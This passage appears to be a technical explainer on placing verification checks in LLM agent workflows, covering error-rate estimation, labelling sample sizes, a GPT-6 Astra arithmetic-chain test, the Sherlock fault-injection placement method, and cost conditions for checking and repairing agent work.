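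| Detection probability (d) | False-rejection rate (f) | Runs that finish without an error | Expected cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | – | 44% | 16.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 48% | 35.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 58% | 36.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 69% | 36.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 91% | 37.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 62% | 46.7 |

A developer who believes that d is 0.6 when it is really 0.2 pays more than twice as much as with no checks, and gains four percentage points instead of 25. The developer won't notice the mistake from the bill, because a checker with a d of 0.2 costs almost the same to run as one with a d of 0.6. The rejection rate won't help much either, since the better checker rejects 12.5% of attempts and the worse one 10.5%. The developer can only tell them apart by using steps that trusted labels mark as wrong.

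The false-rejection rate f mainly affects cost. Raising f from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the cost by 28% and lowers the success rate by seven percentage points.

The forecast also depends on e. With d = 0.6 and f = 0.1, success is 83% if e is half the assumed 0.05 and 46% if it is double. Long runs are even more sensitive to these estimates, because the chance of success falls roughly exponentially with the number of errors that get through. Over 160 steps, a checker with d = 0.9 leaves 39% of runs without an error and one with d = 0.95 leaves 63%, although the second catches only five more errors per hundred.

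A weak checker can greatly increase the work needed to reach a reliability target. Suppose the developer wants 90% of the 16-step runs to be right and accepts a step only after it passes enough repeated checks. With d = 0.6, three independent checks per attempt are enough, and the run takes the equivalent of about 92 agent steps. With d = 0.2, each attempt needs 18 checks, and the run takes the equivalent of about 2,100 agent steps. Both figures are optimistic for an LLM judge, which tends to miss the same errors on every pass.

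### How many errors a developer has to see

The precision of an error rate depends mostly on the number of errors observed, not on the number of steps. If errors are independent, the relative uncertainty is roughly one divided by the square root of that number.

| Errors observed | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate | Steps to label at e = 0.05 | Steps to label at e = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
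| 4 | 0.27 to 2.6 | 80 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 0.48 to 1.8 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 40 | 0.71 to 1.4 | 800 | 40,000 |
| 400 | 0.90 to 1.1 | 8,000 | 400,000 |

Ten errors therefore determine e to within about a factor of two, which is precise enough for deciding how often to check. If 10 of 200 steps are wrong, the estimate is 5%, with an interval from 2.4% to 9.0%. A developer who checks every four steps does at most about 3% more work than necessary if the true rate is in that interval. But across the same interval, the success rate of an unchecked 16-step run ranges from 22% to 68%.

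At e = 0.001, four errors are enough to choose a spacing, because being off by a factor of four does little harm. Finding four errors still takes about 4,000 labelled steps.

The detection probability d needs its own sample of wrong steps. If a checker catches 6 of 10 wrong steps, the interval for d runs from 26% to 88%, which puts the success rate of the invoice run between 51% and 89%. If it catches 60 of 100, the success rate is between 63% and 76%. At e = 0.05, finding 100 natural errors means labelling about 2,000 random steps. Planted faults need less labelling, but they give a good estimate of d only if the checker catches them as often as real ones.

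A developer who labels n independent steps will find no errors with probability (1 − e)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about 3/n for e, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Finding no errors in 300 steps therefore means that e is probably below 1%, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 3,000 error-free steps. The interval given earlier for a judge with no false rejections in 100 cases reached 3.6% instead of 3% because it was two-sided.

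Planning with this upper limit is cautious and adds fairly little work. After 100 steps without an error, the limit is 3% and the best spacing is five steps at c = 1. If the true rate is 0.3%, checking every five steps takes 9% more work than the best spacing for that rate. The limit is higher for important steps that the agent has rarely taken. After 30 payments without a mistake, the error rate for payments could still be almost 10%.

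All of these sample sizes assume independent steps, which steps from one run are not. If the folder of invoices is incomplete, it can affect every later step, so labelling a sixteenth step adds much less information than labelling a step from another run. A standard correction is

effective number of steps = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of steps per run and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same run. With 16 steps and ρ = 0.2, four labelled steps are worth one independent step.

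Errors in runs of the same task can also share a cause. In the earlier bootstrap example, all the errors fell in ten of the 50 tasks, so the 3,200 steps were worth only about 220 independent ones. Since e counts only the first lasting error in a run, ten errors require ten failed runs, which should come from different tasks. The 3/n limit also assumes independence. If 50 runs of 16 steps contain no errors and the steps are independent, the limit is 3/800, or about 0.4% per step. If errors occur only in a few difficult runs, n is 50, and the sample shows only that fewer than about 6% of runs are difficult in this way.

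### A forecast tested on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested whether estimates from one set of runs can predict the cost and success of another. They used GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on chains of 16 arithmetic steps. In each step, the model multiplied a number by a given constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits of the result. An error in one step carried through to the end.

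They estimated e and c on a calibration set, and kept the resulting forecasts fixed while they ran new chains. The error rate was 0.049 per step. A check in which the model answered yes or no used 0.874 times as many tokens as a step.

| Quantity | Forecast | Measured on new chains |
|---|---|---|
| Chains correct without checks | 44.8% | 51 of 100 |
| Error rate per step within a chain | 4.89% | 4.89% |
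| Attempts per stretch, check after every step | 1.051 | 1.049 |
| Attempts per stretch, check every 4 steps | 1.222 | 1.208 |
| Attempts per stretch, one check at the end | 2.230 | 2.083 |
| Cost of a chain, check every 4 steps, c = 1 | 24.4 | 24.2 (22.3 to 26.3) |
| Cost of a chain under the chosen policy, c = 0.874 | 25.2 | 25.2 (24.1 to 26.4) |

The success forecast is within the sampling error, but 100 chains test it only loosely. The interval for 51 successes is about 41% to 61%, which fits any constant error rate between 3.1% and 5.4%. The attempt counts are a stronger test of the cost formula because they determine how much work the agent repeats.

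The policy test was closer to a developer's decision. The candidates were no checks, several attempts at each step with a vote, a model check after every step, rollback at regular intervals, and a combination of step checks and rollback. Zhao and colleagues wanted at most 10% of chains to fail. Using a rule fixed in advance, they chose rollback with a check every four steps. They then ran each policy on 100 new chains. The chosen policy had one failure and was the cheapest that met the target.

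The match at 25.2 is less clear than it looks. With e = 0.049 and c = 0.874, the cost formula gives 23.8, which is below the measured interval, and the paper doesn't explain how it calculated its forecast of 25.2. The run with c = 1 also had a lower total cost than the run with a smaller c, although reducing c should reduce the total.

In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues counted a perfect check as 1, 4 and 16 steps of work, and the formula correctly predicted which spacing needed the least total work each time. When a check counted as 16 steps, however, the formula gave a total of 71.7 for checking every eight steps and 71.5 for a single check at the end. These totals are so close that the correct prediction was partly luck, and the wrong choice would have added almost no work.

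The more serious limits concern the checks and the task. A program checked each stretch by combining the constants from its steps into a single calculation and comparing the result with the model's answer. This program could have done the whole task itself, and its check cost of 0.874 came from the model's yes-or-no check. The policy test therefore supports using e and c to choose a spacing when a perfect check exists, but it doesn't support forecasts that rely on estimated values of d and f for an LLM judge. The model's own checks were less predictable, because their acceptance rates differed between natural errors, planted errors and correct answers.

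Error rates differed sharply between states of the chain, and a statistical model that allowed for this described the failures on new chains much better than one with a single rate. The single rate was still good enough for choosing the spacing, as the flat cost curve suggests. It would be a poor guide to how many votes each step needs, because extra votes help little at a state where most votes go to the same wrong answer. A policy of 15 votes per step got all six of its test chains right, but it used 240 model calls per chain.

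Arithmetic chains are also a narrow test of an agent. GPT-6 Astra answered 70 chains of 16 linked problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, each in a single call. It got every problem right in 64 of the chains, which corresponds to an error rate of about 0.6% per problem, an eighth of its rate on arithmetic.

### Placing checks by the damage an error does

The cost formula assumes that every uncaught error ruins the result, but in practice some errors do more damage than others. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measures this damage by planting faults. It decides which model calls to check in workflows where several calls pass results to one another.

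The procedure starts with a normal run of the workflow. A fault then goes into one call, the workflow reruns everything that depends on it, and Ro and colleagues record how much the accuracy of the final answer drops. The average drop over many faults is that call's vulnerability. Three kinds of fault, with frequencies adapted from an earlier study of failures in multi-agent systems, make up the mix:

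| Fault | How it enters the workflow | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads its task or role | Changed instructions | 28.6% |
| The agent loses earlier information | Part or all of the history removed | 18.7% |
| The agent reasons or executes badly | Output replaced by a faulty one | 52.7% |

The tests covered more than 100 workflows and over 15,000 runs. Faults in the last call did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did the least, because later calls often corrected them. Among the middle calls, those that combined more inputs were more vulnerable. The number of later calls that used a call's result made little difference.

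The placement rule checks the last call, then the first, then the middle calls with the most inputs, until the budget runs out. It gave higher final accuracy than evenly spaced or random checks with the same budget and method for choosing checkers. The complete system raised accuracy by 18.3% on average over a version without checks, but that figure also includes the gain from choosing a suitable checker for each call.

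Rough estimates are enough for this method, because the rule uses only the ranking of the calls. An error of a third in a call's estimated vulnerability matters only if it changes which calls get a check. However, the ranking is biased towards the last call, since no later call can repair a fault there. It also leaves out how often errors occur at each call, because every call receives the same mix of faults. A placement model for the invoice workflow would need each step's error rate multiplied by the damage its errors do. A currency conversion that fails half the time may deserve a check even if an average fault there does less damage than one in the final report.

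Ro and colleagues removed the randomness from the model's answers during the fault tests, so the damage may differ in normal use. Their main agent model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A stronger agent might repair more of the errors it receives. Planting faults also requires example tasks with known final answers.

Some of their checks were far more expensive than the ones considered so far, taking up to 28.9 times as long as the call they checked and costing up to 53.2 times as much. The system continues with later calls while a check runs and discards that work if the check changes the result too much. On three benchmarks, this cut the average time to the final checked answer by 22% to 49%. The savings depend on how often a check leaves the answer unchanged. That was commonly above 60% to 80% of the time on instruction, code and mathematics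 tasks, but only 10% to 13% for some checkers on tool use.

### Checks that catch only inherited errors

A check doesn't always inspect the step that was just finished. In the model of *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, each agent in a chain checks the work it receives and then adds its own, which may contain a new error. If g is the probability of a new error and ρ the probability that the check catches an inherited one, the share of wrong work after each step is

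next share = g + (1 − g) × (1 − ρ) × current share

In a long chain, this share settles at g / (g + ρ − gρ). With g = 0.05, it is 8% for ρ = 0.6 and 21% for ρ = 0.2. Even a perfect check leaves 5%, because errors from the latest step have not been checked yet. The same check holds the share at its level however long the chain gets, but without a check the share rises towards 100%. With g = 0.1, the share after 25 steps is 93% without a check and 16% with ρ = 0.6.

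This result differs from the Sherlock rule of checking the last call before anything else because the two methods put the check in different places. Sherlock's check reads the last call's output, so it can catch an error made there, while the chain model leaves the final output unchecked. A developer who uses a formula therefore has to know whether d refers to a step's input or its output.

The estimate of g matters more when the check is weaker. Raising g from 5% to 6% increases the wrong share by 1.6 points when ρ is 0.6 and by 3.4 points when ρ is 0.2.

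The model also gives a condition for when a check is worth its price:

check cost ≤ (cost of wrong work) × (1 − g) × μ × ρ

where μ is the probability that the incoming work is wrong. Suppose μ is 20%, g is 5% and a check costs one agent step. With ρ = 0.6, the check pays if a wrong result costs at least 8.8 agent steps. With ρ = 0.2, it pays only from 26 steps. After an effective earlier check, μ might be 2%, and the limits would be ten times as high.

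The paper also simulates a check that sometimes becomes unreliable without warning, such as a test that depends on a failing tool. A noisy signal gives partial information about the check's condition. In one scenario, a policy that switched checks in response to the signal left 13.7% of the work wrong, compared with 18.3% for the best fixed mixture of checks at the same cost. The advantage disappeared when the signal carried no information or when the same check was best in both conditions.

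These results come from simulations with rates chosen by hand, except for a pilot with nine model requests, which didn't test the placement rule. The analysis also assumes that catching an error repairs it at no cost and that checks never add errors.

The last assumption matters for agents that repair their work. In the model used by *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), the expected gain from another round of repair is

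gain = (1 − b) × α − b × β

where b is the probability that the current plan is already correct, α the probability that a repair fixes a wrong plan, and β the probability that it breaks a correct one. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, repair helps as long as b is below 83%. A developer who estimates b at 60%, give or take 10 points, can go ahead with the repair. At 80%, give or take 10 points, the gain could be positive or negative, and the estimate isn't good enough. The paper proves that if the estimated gain is above or below the threshold by more than its error margin, the decision is right with at least the margin's level of confidence.

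The same test shows how many labels a checker needs. Suppose a wrong invoice report takes 15 agent steps to correct, and the other values are as in the example above. The check is then worth running if ρ is above 35%. If it catches 6 of 10 wrong cases, the interval for ρ starts at 26%, so the developer can't be sure the check is worth running. If it catches 12 of 20, the interval starts at 36%, which is just enough. If a wrong report takes 100 steps to correct, the threshold is only about 5%, and the first ten cases would have been enough.
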